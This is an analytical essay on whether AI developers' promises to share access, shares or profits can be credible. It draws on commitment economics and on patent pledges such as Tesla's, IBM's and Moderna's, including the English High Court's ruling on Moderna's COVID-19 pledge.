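# Can AI developers credibly commit to sharing the benefits of their technology?

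## What makes a promise to share credible

Benefit sharing means giving people outside a company access to its technology, a stake in its ownership or part of its profits. Leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have promised the public all three. Many of these promises concern a future in which the developers are far richer, and the people who stand to gain have signed no contract and paid nothing. The credibility of the promises depends largely on what would happen to a company that broke one.

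Companies have made similar promises about their patents for decades. Governments grant patents, which let their owners stop others from making, using or selling an invention, or charge them for permission. A patent usually expires twenty years after the application. A patent pledge is a public, voluntary and unpaid promise by a patent owner to limit how it enforces its patents.

Contreras's *Patent Pledges* (2015) gave the first comprehensive description of patent pledges. The patent owners he studied made commitments to the public at large, or to large segments of a market, without direct compensation. They also kept title to the patents, so a pledge falls somewhere between full commercial use of a patent and giving it up altogether. Examples include Tesla's 2014 announcement that it would not sue people who used its technology in good faith, and IBM's promise not to assert hundreds of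 patents against open source software (programs whose code anyone may use and change). Ford's 2015 offer to license its electric-vehicle patents does not quite fit, because Ford made no commitment about the price. Contreras began collecting pledges in 2013 and had more than 300 by 2020, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *University of Copenhagen Assumes Stewardship of the Patent Pledge Database* (2025).

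### Access, ownership and profits

A developer that promises access commits to letting people use its technology, perhaps cheaply or in a form that suits them. In September 2026, for example, frontier AI labs (the companies that build the most capable models) were among 60 organizations that set out to help more than three billion people use AI in their own languages within five years, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026).

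Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, made a promise of ownership in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a fund that it wholly owns.

Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have promised everyday people a share of the profits their companies expect to earn. Neither company had settled how the sharing would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

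These promises differ in how soon a company can fulfill them. A developer can give away shares or open access today, and users will notice if it closes access again. But it cannot share profits it has not yet made, so a promise of profits has to hold until the company earns them. People worry most about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Proposals such as the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, are aimed at that case.

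### Time inconsistency

A promise suffers from time inconsistency when it is worth making today but no longer worth keeping when it falls due. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, analyzed this problem in government policy, using a flood plain as one example. Suppose a government wants nobody to build there and announces that it will not pay for dams or levees. People would stay away if they believed the announcement. But they can foresee that once houses are built, the government will find it best to protect them, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

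Patents are another of their examples. Once an invention exists, the public benefits most if anyone may copy it, so a government deciding at that point would refuse the patent. Inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent. Economists therefore compare rules, such as patent terms of different lengths, by asking how people would behave under each.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. In the two-period version, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and S measures how well things turn out for society. People look ahead, so their early decision depends on both policies: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their later decision is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits until period 2 to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given and picks the policy at which

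∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

For the plan that is best from the outset, the left-hand side has a further term:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

Here ∂X₁/∂π₂ is the effect that the expected later policy has on what people do beforehand. By period 2 people have already acted, so the term drops out of the government's calculation, and the government has a reason to depart from its plan.

An AI company that promises to share its future profits is in much the same position. The promise may lead engineers to join, customers to sign up, and legislators to hold off on a new tax. Once they have acted, the company has benefited from the promise whether or not it later pays.

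This argument does not require bad faith. Kydland and Prescott found the inconsistency even though they assumed a policymaker with fixed and agreed goals who understands the consequences of each decision. An executive could make a promise sincerely and, when it came due, honestly conclude that the money would do more good inside the company. Companies also face a temptation that the well-meaning government in the model does not, because the money they keep belongs to their own shareholders.

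### Binding oneself

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He was interested in people who gain by making a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

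Schelling's example is a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so will not convince the seller. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who can see the bet has to believe him. Schelling also noted that the seller could undo the commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

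Schelling noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. He explained that a company nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody could rely on its promises.

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied similar reasoning to trade between firms. He used the term "hostage" for something valuable that a firm loses if it breaks the deal, and described credible commitments as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship. A promise to the public fits this description poorly because, although the company may put something at risk, the public puts up nothing in return and, for the most part, has no deal to walk away from.

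### When a company keeps its word

A simple condition captures most of this. Suppose the day has come on which a company must share something, and its managers compare keeping the promise with breaking it. Let G be the gain from breaking it, p the chance that a court enforces it, L the loss if a court does, and R the cost in reputation, customers and staff. A company that breaks its promise gains G, loses R, and loses L with probability p, which makes an expected loss of pL. So it keeps the promise while

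G ≤ pL + R.

This tool shows which quantities matter, but it is rough. It leaves out managers who would keep their word at a loss, and it counts R in full whether or not anybody sues.

As a hypothetical example, if p is 0.3, L is $5 billion and R is $2 billion, then pL is $1.5 billion and the right-hand side is $3.5 billion. If the company would gain $1 billion by breaking the promise, it keeps its word, because it expects that breaking it would leave it $2.5 billion worse off. If it would gain $50 billion, it breaks the promise and expects to be $46.5 billion better off, even though the wording of the promise, the court and the managers are the same.

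Modest increases in p, L or R would not make the $50 billion promise credible. Even if enforcement were certain (p = 1), the right-hand side would rise only to $7 billion. With p at 0.3, L alone would have to rise to $160 billion, or R alone to $48.5 billion.

The example holds L fixed, but a court might order the company to hand over everything it had kept back, making L equal to G. The condition then becomes G ≤ pG + R, or G ≤ R/(1 − p). With the invented values of p and R, the promise holds for gains of up to about $2.9 billion, slightly less than with a fixed L. But at a p of 0.96, it holds for gains of up to $50 billion. For very large promises, then, a remedy that scales with the promise helps a great deal, but only if the chance of winning in court is also high.

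### Ways to strengthen a promise

A promise to share is more credible if a breach is easy to prove and somebody has a clear right to sue. A vague promise makes a breach hard to prove and the right to sue unclear. Schelling described an American aid agency that declared in 1950 that it would give larger allotments to Marshall Plan countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The agency had not set the base figures, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and few had reason to take the plan seriously. A promise to share "the benefits of AI" has the same problem, whereas anyone can check a promise of 5% of a company's shares.

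Patent pledges often start with low credibility. In an interview with Dan O'Connor for the website Patent Progress, Contreras argued that a one-sided statement on a web page has none of the attributes the law requires of a contract, and that contract law is often a poor tool for enforcing it. AI developers' pledges can have the same problem. OpenAI made a patent pledge in 2024, and *OpenAI's patent pledge* (2025) attributes doubts about the pledge's enforceability to its broad conditions on users' behaviour and its lack of explicit time limits.

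A company can raise L by arranging a larger penalty for breaking its promise. It could write a fixed sum, payable on breach, into a contract, or agree in advance that a court may order it to keep the promise in full. The company has to be able to pay the penalty, since, as Schelling pointed out, a contractor with no assets cannot convincingly promise to pay damages.

R depends on who knows about the promise and whether it was kept. Schelling thought that staking one's reputation was a potent way to commit, and sometimes the only way, but that it works only if other people learn these things. He also described how people get out of commitments by reinterpreting them, so that a retreat looks consistent with the original words. A company that promised to "benefit humanity" can easily do this by pointing to the usefulness of its products and saying that it has already delivered. Loose wording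 therefore lowers R as well as p.

The remaining option is to transfer shares, money or technology now to a recipient the company does not control. The company then has nothing left to withhold, so G drops to roughly zero and the other quantities hardly matter. A partial transfer also helps. In the invented example, a company that gave away $46.5 billion immediately would have $3.5 billion left to give, and the threat of a lawsuit and a damaged reputation could be just enough to protect that amount.

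The recipient's independence makes a transfer of shares credible. If a company moves shares into a fund that it owns, its directors can still decide later what to do with them, and outsiders must again rely on a promise. Similarly, Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor whom Pollard and Grantham-Philips interviewed, saw Anthropic's share commitment as more of an intention for the future than an act in the present.

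Paying in instalments falls between promising and transferring, and it helps mainly when the early instalments are large. Schelling imagined two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Either may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid, but if they split the money into many small contributions, neither ever risks more than one of them. This works less well for a company's promise to the public, because the public has no payments of its own to stop if the company quits. A company that quits after the first instalment saves all the later ones, so G is the whole unpaid remainder.

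### Patent pledges as a comparison

Patent pledges are a useful comparison because a company that makes one binds itself, without payment, to people it has not named. A start-up that relies on a pledge may not have existed when the company made it. The people AI developers promise to benefit are in the same position. Ordinary commercial contracts are a worse comparison because each side knows the other, holds a signed document and has a clear reason to sue if the other breaks the contract.

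In Schelling's house sale, the seller could undo the buyer's commitment by paying off the third party. Nobody can buy a release from a promise made to the public, because no one person can grant it. The drawback is that no one person has the job of complaining when the company falls short.

Patent pledges are probably easier to monitor than promises to share profits. A patent owner breaks its pledge by suing someone or threatening to, and the target finds out. A company might distribute less profit than it promised without outsiders noticing, through accounting choices such as when to recognize profit. So a good record of keeping patent pledges would not by itself show that promises to share profits are credible.

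The main reason for doubt is the size of the sums. A company that pledges its patents gives up licence fees and the option to sue, but it keeps selling its own products. AI developers are talking about sharing parts of the companies themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives that figure for the end of 2025; the foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Pollard and Grantham-Philips put Anthropic's valuation earlier in 2026 at close to $1 trillion. Five percent of that is about $50 billion, the same amount that broke the promise in the invented example. If transformative AI arrives, the profits at stake could be larger still.

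The damage a company would suffer to its reputation by breaking its promise may grow along with what it would gain. A trillion-dollar company with hundreds of millions of users has more reputation to lose than a small one, and if both grew at the same rate, lessons from patents would transfer fairly well. In the extreme case, though, a company with transformative AI might need far fewer staff, and its customers might have nowhere else to go. It would then lose less by breaking its promise just as it stood to gain more.

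## What companies give up in a patent pledge, and why

The terms of a patent pledge, and the company's reasons for making it, largely determine G, the gain from breaking it.

### The terms

Contreras counted the promises in his database by type as of January 2015, leaving out those that companies made within standards-setting bodies. In 128 cases, companies had promised not to assert their patents or to license them without royalties. Another 20 were FRAND commitments, promises to license the patents needed for a technical standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Smaller numbers of promises capped the royalty, fixed its calculation method, or ruled out asking a court to stop a rival's sales.

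A decade later, Contreras (2025), in *Patent pledges as portfolio management tools*, sorted pledges by their legal structure. Type A is a unilateral covenant, a promise made by the patent owner alone. Type B is a bilateral commitment between two parties. Type C is a public license, open to anyone who meets its terms. The structure matters most when somebody tries to enforce a pledge.

*Patent pledges, open IP, or patent pools* (Ehrnsperger and Tietze, 2019) classifies 60 pledges by 80 organizations according to what they offer users. Most of the pledges came from a list published by Contreras. Ehrnsperger and Tietze derived three dimensions from the pledge texts: who may use the patents, what users pay, and whether conditions apply. Each dimension has two values, which makes eight types.

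| Who may use the patents | Price | Pledges without conditions | Pledges with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Free | 5 | 19 |
| Anyone | Reasonable fee | 9 | 12 |
| A specified group | Free | 3 | 11 |
| A specified group | Reasonable fee | 1 | 0 |

Only five of the 60 pledges were free to everyone without conditions. The most common condition, in 25 pledges, limited users to a particular field or territory. Another 21 required users not to assert their own patents against the pledging company. Lawyers call this condition defensive termination when breaking it ends the pledge for that user. Three pledges had a time limit, including Toyota's 2015 offer of free use of its fuel-cell vehicle patents until the end of 2020. Most of the sample, 47 of the 60 pledges, came from computing and telecommunications.

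### The motives

Contreras also sorted pledges into four classes by motive, though one pledge can have several motives. The classes differ in when the company benefits, and so in how much incentive it has to break its promise later.

Companies most often pledge patents to induce others to adopt a technology they favour. In 2011 Bank of America, Facebook, Comcast, Google and others began designing a method for blocking emails with forged senders. Each contributor promised not to assert its patents against anyone who used the method, because these companies stood to gain far more from a drop in fraud than from licence fees, and would keep gaining for as long as people used it.

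Inducement also explains most FRAND commitments. Once a manufacturer has built its products around a standard, it cannot easily switch to another, so a patent owner could wait until then to demand a very high royalty. This is another case of time inconsistency, and the commitment is meant to reassure manufacturers before they invest. Some economists and lawyers doubt that such demands are much of a problem in practice.

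A company makes a collective-action pledge hoping that others will follow. Several computing and telecommunications companies have promised not to sell patents to firms that buy them only to sue. Verizon's general counsel, for example, admitted at a symposium in 2013 that the company had made such sales, called them wrong and said they had stopped. A company gains little from its own restraint alone, so it has less reason to keep its pledge if its rivals drop theirs.

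Companies usually limit their own patent rights to reassure someone with power over them, usually a regulator. In early 2012 Apple, Microsoft and Google each told the US Department of Justice that they would not seek court orders against manufacturers that used certain wireless standards. The department was then reviewing several large deals, including Google's $12 billion purchase of Motorola Mobility. It approved them and cited the pledges as key factors. Time inconsistency is severe in such cases because the company gets its approval at once but has to keep its promise for years. After that, its main reason to keep the promise is that the regulator could make its next deal harder.

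Philanthropic pledges support a social cause. In 2011, for example, 33 web companies promised not to be the first to use software patents against companies with fewer than 25 people. Contreras thought few such pledges were purely philanthropic, since the companies may benefit from the cause themselves and get good publicity, much of it on the day of the announcement.

Contreras worked from public documents. For *Motives for Patent Pledges*, Ehrnsperger and Tietze (2019) analyzed 50 published pledge statements and also interviewed 22 patent experts, 15 of whom had worked for an organization that made a pledge. All eight managers in their earlier pilot study, from small firms around Cambridge, were wary of pledges. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its abstract lists 13 motives in three groups while its results list 15 in four.

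About 92% of the interviewees from pledging organizations gave strong evidence that the aim was to spread a technology and build up the industry around it. The figures for other aims were 58% for reputation and publicity, 50% for easing fears of patent suits, and 42% for helping society. These percentages fit a group of 12 but not 15, since half of 15 is not a whole number. If the group was 12, each person accounts for about eight percentage points.

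None of the 50 published statements gave reputation as a motive. Companies are unlikely to admit to that motive, so their announcements are a poor guide to why they made their pledges. One interviewee described a pledger who posed as a "white knight" while "not actually giving up that much".

### IBM and open source software

In January 2005 IBM promised not to assert 500 US patents, which it listed by number, against the development, use or distribution of open source software. The promise also covered the same patents in other countries. IBM could still assert them against companies that sold ordinary commercial software.

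IBM had a business reason to do this. It sold servers that ran Linux, an open source operating system, and services to companies that used Linux. Outside programmers improved the system, and fear of patent suits could have driven them away. Contreras quotes the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who observed that within four years IBM's revenue from Linux-related services grew from almost nothing to twice its revenue from all patent-related sources. Robert Merges, another legal scholar, saw IBM's support for Linux as essentially a move against Microsoft.

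Benkler's comparison allows a rough test of the condition G ≤ pL + R. If P is IBM's yearly income from all its patents, treated as pure profit, its Linux services brought in 2P at the time. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a tenth of this was profit and that suing open source developers would have cost IBM half of the business. R, the lost profit, is then 0.1P a year, not counting any lost server sales. Even if no court would ever have enforced the pledge (p = 0), IBM would have gained by breaking it only if the 500 pledged patents could earn more than a tenth of what all its patents earned. It would have had to collect that money from open source developers, many of whom had little to pay with.

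IBM probably did not need a court to make it keep its patent pledge, but it had so much to lose by breaking the pledge only because it was in the Linux business. If IBM had left that business, the pledge would have depended on the courts and on IBM's general reputation.

### Tesla and "good faith"

Tesla's reasons in 2014 were similar to IBM's. Electric cars were competing mainly with petrol cars, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that every maker of electric cars would benefit from a "common, rapidly-evolving technology platform". *Patent Pledge and Technological Innovation* (Wang, 2025) emphasizes charging. Tesla's fast chargers delivered up to 90 kilowatts, against 50 for the main rival standards, but they could become the norm only if other carmakers and equipment makers adapted their products to them. California had also begun to give nearly twice as many clean-car credits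 to long-range models that could recharge to 80% in under fifteen minutes, and credits were an important source of revenue for Tesla.

After critics complained that its original announcement was imprecise, Tesla published fuller terms. It "irrevocably" pledged not to sue anyone for infringing its patents through activity relating to electric vehicles or related equipment, for as long as that party acted in good faith. The pledge covers all patents Tesla owns now or in the future, except those it owns jointly and those it acquires with a restriction that prevents it from pledging them.

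The scope of the pledge depends mostly on how it defines good faith. A user no longer counts as acting in good faith if it or any affiliated company does any of several things.

The first is to assert "any patent or other intellectual property right" against Tesla. This covers trademarks and copyrights as well as patents, and the right need not relate to cars. Helping someone else sue, or having a financial stake in the suit, also counts. A large company with its own patents therefore gets access to Tesla's patents in exchange for giving up the use of its own against Tesla. The law professor Adam Mosoff argued in 2014 that such a condition amounts to a traditional cross-licence, in which two companies let each other use their patents.

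A user also stops counting as acting in good faith if it asserts a patent against anyone else over electric vehicle technology. This goes further than ordinary defensive termination, which protects only the pledging company. Suppose a battery start-up used one of Tesla's patents and a large carmaker then copied the start-up's own invention. If the start-up sued the carmaker for patent infringement, it would lose the protection of Tesla's pledge. An established manufacturer may find this a fair exchange for fewer patent suits in the industry, but a young company whose main asset is a patent might do better not to use Tesla's patents.

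The definition also rules out challenging any Tesla patent, or helping or funding a challenge. A company that believes one of the patents is invalid has to choose between contesting it and relying on the pledge.

Finally, users may not sell a "knock-off", meaning a product that imitates the design or appearance of a Tesla or suggests a link with the company. This clause is the vaguest because it does not specify how close the resemblance must be.

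The definition has no provision for a company to regain good faith by dropping its suit or challenge. A user could lose its protection because of something an affiliate did years earlier.

### Tesla's suit against CAP-XX

The definition came up in a dispute over supercapacitors, which store and release energy much faster than batteries. According to Alliance News' *Cap-XX shares soar after settlement with Tesla in patent litigation*, Tesla bought Maxwell Technologies, a Californian manufacturer, for $218 million in May 2019. That September CAP-XX, an Australian competitor, sued Maxwell for infringing its patents. In July 2023 Tesla filed its own complaint in Texas (Tesla, 2023), accusing CAP-XX of infringing two patents on carbon electrodes that had come from Maxwell.

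Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Sues Cap-XX Over EV Battery Patents, Recalling Musk Pledge* (2023) said the suit called the pledge into question. Tesla said it was responding to the 2019 case (Insurance Journal, 2023). Wang writes that Tesla accused CAP-XX of breaching the pledge's good-faith condition, but in the part of the complaint that Insurance Journal quoted, Tesla relies only on its ownership of Maxwell's patents.

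Tesla had a strong case under the terms of the pledge, with one gap. The definition of good faith covers the user's affiliated companies, but the clause on suits against Tesla doesn't mention Tesla's subsidiaries. CAP-XX could have argued that it had sued Maxwell, not Tesla. Tesla could have replied that Maxwell was then a third party, and that suing a third party also ends good faith if the dispute concerns equipment for electric vehicles. If CAP-XX's own products had nothing to do with electric vehicles, the pledge did not cover them anyway. The pledge would have protected CAP-XX only if its own products counted as vehicle equipment and Maxwell's did not, but both companies made capacitors for electric vehicles.

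No court settled the point. In December 2023 a Delaware jury found against CAP-XX's patents in the original case, according to CAP-XX's *Update on Patent Infringement* (2023). The company abandoned its appeal two months later. It then announced in its *Litigation Settlement Agreement with Tesla, Inc* (2024) that it had settled everything with Tesla on confidential terms, without a material payment to Tesla. The Texas case closed in May 2024 without a ruling on the merits, according to PatSnap's *Tesla v. CAP-XX*.

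Tesla's gain from suing was bargaining power against CAP-XX, which was already suing Tesla's subsidiary. The good-faith clause made p very small, because a court would probably have found that Tesla was free to sue. R was probably small too, since few customers would resent a countersuit. So the pledge did little to restrain Tesla, and CAP-XX got little from it.

The clause may still help the pledge survive. A company that had unconditionally promised never to sue anyone would gain a lot by breaking that promise as soon as a competitor attacked it. Tesla's terms let it fight back without breaking its word, which makes the promise easier to keep but extends it to fewer companies.

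Tesla has more reason to keep its pledge to a user that stays within the terms, such as a carmaker that adopts its charging connector. Wang notes that Ford and General Motors have adopted the charging standard, and Tesla earns a markup on the electricity it sells at its stations. Suing such companies could drive them back to another connector, which makes R large, and the written terms would make a breach easier to prove. The pledge offers weaker protection for patents on batteries or motors. In 2014 Tesla gained if rivals built better electric cars, because the market was tiny. Now that those rivals compete for its customers, G is larger, and Tesla has less to lose by breaking the pledge than it would with charging.

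### Do companies pledge only what costs them little?

Some companies give up little in a patent pledge. Myriad Genetics, a diagnostics company that held patents on genes linked to breast cancer, came under public pressure over its prices and its threats against academic laboratories. It promised not to use its patents to impede non-commercial academic research. Contreras judged that Myriad gave up relatively little by doing this, and the pledge allowed the company to present itself to the Supreme Court as a supporter of research. He also noted that a company with low-value patents is better off pledging them for the publicity than leaving them unused.

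The evidence does not show that pledged patents are worthless. Contreras cites a 2011 study by Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers of the Eco-Patent Commons, through which large companies pledged environmental patents. The companies had pledged a very small part of their portfolios, but those patents did not appear substantially less valuable than the rest. Tesla, by contrast, pledged nearly all of its patents.

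A company can give up little by pledging a valuable patent. Open source developers could have feared being sued over IBM's 500 patents, so the promise was worth something to them, but IBM earned more by selling Linux services than it could have by suing. A pledge's terms can also limit what the company gives up, as the end date did in Toyota's pledge.

A low cost to the company is a poor reason to distrust its patent pledge. If sharing serves the company's own interest, it would gain little by breaking the pledge, and might even lose, so it will keep its promise without anybody watching. A company that gave away its most profitable patents for nothing would look more generous, but it would be tempted every year to go back on its promise. Users should ask how much they are getting, but that is a separate question from whether the pledge will last.

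This defence applies to some of the AI developers' promises better than to others. A developer that offers cheap access may win users and programmers who build on its models, much as IBM did with Linux. A promise to hand over profits has no comparable benefit for the developer. It may bring goodwill, but the shareholders lose every dollar the developer shares.

The defence also lasts only as long as the company's interest does, and companies change their licensing policies when competition changes. In the 1930s, according to Ehrnsperger and Tietze, Du Pont held a monopoly on moisture-proof cellophane and licensed it to just one other company, at a high price. After Dow Chemical brought out a rival packaging material, Du Pont offered reasonable terms to companies it had previously turned away. Competition led Du Pont to share its technology more widely, and a company whose competitors had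 disappeared would have an incentive to share less. A pledge would then protect its users only if one of them could take the company to court and win.

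## When a court will hold a company to its pledge

A dispute over a patent pledge usually starts when the patent owner sues someone for using the technology. The user responds that the owner promised not to sue, and a judge has to decide whether a statement on a web page or in a press release is legally binding, and for how long. The legal rules largely determine p, the chance that a court enforces the promise. They also affect L, because under some rules a company that breaks its promise owes everything it promised, and under others it owes only as much as fairness requires.

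Maracke and Metzger (2016), in *Playing Nice with Patents*, examined the rules that might apply in American and German law. No court had yet ruled on any of the voluntary pledges they discussed, so they had to argue from similar cases.

### The routes in American law

The simplest defence is consent. A patent gives its owner only the right to stop others from using the invention, so an owner who promises not to use that right has in effect given permission. In 1927 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case about radio patents, that an owner can grant a licence without any formal step if their words or conduct let another person properly infer consent and that person acts on it.

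A user gains a lot if a court treats a pledge as a licence. The user's customers may use and resell the licensed product freely, anyone who buys the patent has to respect the licence, and the licence survives the owner's bankruptcy. Maracke and Metzger saw strong arguments for this treatment but no certainty. One reason for doubt is that companies normally license patents to specific firms. Another is that a company may have chosen to make a pledge to avoid the consequences of a licence. But open source licences show that an owner can license something to any member of the public.

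Consent that falls short of a licence is weaker, because the owner can withdraw it. It also works only as a defence. A manufacturer can cite the owner's permission when sued, but nobody can use that permission to make a company pay out money. Enforcing an AI developer's promise to share profits would therefore require one of the stronger rules.

A unilateral contract forms when someone accepts a public offer by acting on it, without replying. The usual example is a reward for finding a lost watch. American law requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning something of value that each side gives in exchange. Most pledges lack consideration because the company typically asks for nothing. Conditions make a pledge such as Tesla's less generous, but they may also make it easier to enforce. A user who accepts defensive termination gives up some freedom to sue, and a court could count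 that as the user's side of a bargain.

Under promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise even if nothing was given in exchange for it. According to the standard summary of American contract law, the promiser must have had reason to expect that the promise would lead people to act, someone must have acted on it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. The judge may limit the remedy to what justice requires. For example, if a company pledged free use of a patent and a user spent $1 million adapting a factory to use it, the user might recover that sum but not the full value of using the patent for free.

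This rule suits public announcements better than contract law does, but the user has to prove that the promise influenced its actions. A firm that had never heard of the patent, or that bought a component already containing the invention, would struggle to prove that. Maracke and Metzger considered revocation a more serious weakness, since the owner can withdraw the promise at any time and leave the user to negotiate for a licence. Selling the patent causes a similar problem, because the new owner made no promise. The American officials who reviewed the Motorola deal in 2012 wanted assurances that the buyers would honour pledges made by the previous owners.

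The last route is waiver, the deliberate surrender of a known right. In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), an English High Court case about vaccine patents, expert witnesses on both sides agreed that under US federal law a waiver takes effect even if nobody relied on it, and that its maker cannot revoke it. That would make waiver the best route for users. But companies that make pledges rarely surrender anything for good. They keep title, attach conditions and often set a time limit, and a judge may see this as temporarily holding off from suing rather than as a waiver.

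### German law

German courts hear a large share of Europe's patent cases, and German law is in some ways more favorable to users of pledged patents. It requires an offer and an acceptance to form a contract, but no consideration. If the wording of a pledge shows an intention to be bound, a court can treat the pledge as an offer and use of the patent as acceptance, even if the user never notifies the owner. The promise that 33 web companies made to small firms in 2011 would fail this test, because its text describes it as not legally binding.

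The kind of contract also affects whether a promise binds later owners of a patent. In 2010 the regional court in Mannheim dealt with a settlement that gave one side a licence and the other only a promise not to sue. The judges took the difference in wording to be deliberate. The promise therefore bound only the parties to the settlement, and a company that later acquired the patent successfully enforced the patent.

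A waiver in Germany requires the patent owner to send a signed declaration to the Patent Office, so it is of little use to someone relying on a press release. Consent is easier to establish. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that people who put pictures online without blocking search engines had consented to Google displaying small copies of them. They could revoke that consent for the future but not for the past. Maracke and Metzger thought the same reasoning could apply to patent pledges, even those that companies label as not binding. They warned that an owner could then change its mind and put a user's investment at risk.

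A user could also argue that an owner who sues after promising not to contradicts its own earlier conduct, which violates the German principle of good faith. This argument has come up in few patent cases, and none of those Maracke and Metzger found involved a pledge.

### Moderna's pledge

The American company Moderna makes vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. On 8 October 2020 it announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against other companies making vaccines for the disease, and that it was willing to license them afterwards. No COVID-19 vaccine had yet been authorized in Europe or the United States, but Pfizer and BioNTech had been working on their own mRNA vaccine since January and had agreed in July to supply the British government with 30 million doses.

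On 7 March 2022 Moderna published what it called an update, saying it would never enforce the patents against companies making vaccines solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It wrote that supply was no longer a barrier in other countries, and that it expected users of its technology there to respect its intellectual property and take licences on commercial terms. Later that year it sued Pfizer and BioNTech in several countries. On 5 May 2023 the emergency committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that COVID-19 was no longer an international emergency.

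In the High Court, Mr Justice Richards had to choose among three dates on which the pledge might have stopped protecting the two companies in Britain.

| Date | Who argued for it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Moderna | Britain had more vaccine than it could use, so supply was no longer a barrier |
| 7 March 2022 | Moderna, as an alternative | The update revoked the pledge outside the 92 countries |
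| 5 May 2023 | Pfizer and BioNTech | The international emergency, and so the pandemic, ended |

Moderna also argued that the pledge had never covered Pfizer and BioNTech, who were already developing their vaccine and denied using Moderna's technology. The judge disagreed because Moderna had addressed the pledge to everyone making vaccines against the pandemic, had acknowledged that others were in development, and had excluded nobody.

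He rejected the July 2021 date as well, because a pandemic affects the whole world and a reasonable reader would not expect it to end country by country. But he also found that Moderna had given manufacturers no test for working out the date. If forced to choose between the two sides' definitions, he preferred the WHO's date. The pledge had therefore not expired by itself in March 2022, so the outcome depended on whether Moderna had been free to revoke it.

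### The forward-looking statements notice

More than half of Moderna's October 2020 statement was about things other than the promise, and it ended with a long paragraph on "forward-looking statements". Publicly traded American companies attach such paragraphs to their announcements because of a 1995 law. Before the law, shareholders often sued when a forecast went wrong. Now a company can escape liability for a forecast by labeling it as forward-looking and adding meaningful warnings about what might change.

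Moderna listed its stance on enforcing its patents among the forward-looking statements in its notice. It called these statements "neither promises nor guarantees", told readers not to rely unduly on them, and said they reflected only its current expectations.

The judge accepted that this was largely standard wording from securities law. He still thought a reasonable vaccine manufacturer would conclude from it that Moderna could change its mind during the pandemic and that, even before it did so, it was not making a promise.

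Pfizer and BioNTech replied that the notice was meant for investors. They also argued that this reading defeated the purpose of the pledge, since nobody would spend heavily on a vaccine if Moderna could start suing the next day. The judge answered that the pledge was still useful, because a manufacturer who needed certainty would learn from it that Moderna was likely to agree to a proper contract. On that view, the pledge was close to an invitation to negotiate.

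The two companies won in part. The judge held that Moderna's statement amounted to consent under the British Patents Act, which doesn't require a contract, and that the consent lasted from 8 October 2020 to 7 March 2022, about 17 of the 31 months they had claimed. But consent can end without notice. The companies had argued for a reasonable time to stop, and the judge refused it because there was no contract from which such a right could come. A manufacturer could therefore start infringing as soon as consent ends, simply by continuing production.

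### Why contract and waiver failed

Pfizer and BioNTech needed a commitment that Moderna could not revoke. They first argued that Moderna had made an offer under the law of Massachusetts, where it has its headquarters, and that they had accepted it by making vaccines.

The judge found no offer, because a company that says it is making no promise does not intend to be bound. The uncertain end date supported the same conclusion. He also considered whether the companies would have accepted an offer if there had been one, and the expert witnesses disagreed on the law. Roderick Ireland, a former chief justice of Massachusetts, testified that performing the requested act while knowing of the offer is enough to accept it. Timothy Murray, who writes a leading treatise on contracts, thought the circumstances can show that the person was not accepting the offer. Someone who returns a lost watch, for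 example, may do so out of honesty rather than for the reward.

The judge preferred Murray's view. Because Pfizer and BioNTech made vaccines knowing of the pledge, they were presumed to have accepted it, but the facts rebutted that presumption. They had started before the pledge, had signed contracts to deliver, and had good commercial reasons to continue whatever Moderna announced. For the same reasons, they had given no consideration.

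The judge rejected the waiver argument on several grounds. Kathleen O'Malley, a retired federal appeals judge, testified for the two companies that a patent owner can waive part of its rights, for example by permanently giving up the right to sue over a particular period. Donald Chisum, the author of a standard work on patent law, worried that anyone could then enforce a temporary promise without having relied on it, which would make the reliance requirement in estoppel and implied licences mean very little. No American court had treated a temporary promise not to sue over a patent as a waiver. The judge agreed with Chisum, though he said he might have been attracted to O'Malley's view if it had had stronger support. He added that a company may retract a waiver until someone has materially changed position because of it, and that an American waiver would in any case be a defence only in American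 courts.

Pfizer and BioNTech weakened their position on several points by accepting that they had no case that they "acted or relied on or were induced by the Pledge". They had already dropped their arguments from estoppel and implied licence, both of which depend on reliance. The admission helped to rebut the presumption that they had accepted an offer, and it meant that Moderna could have retracted a waiver. They probably had little choice but to concede this, since they had designed the vaccine and made their first supply deal before the pledge existed, and they maintained that the technology was their own.

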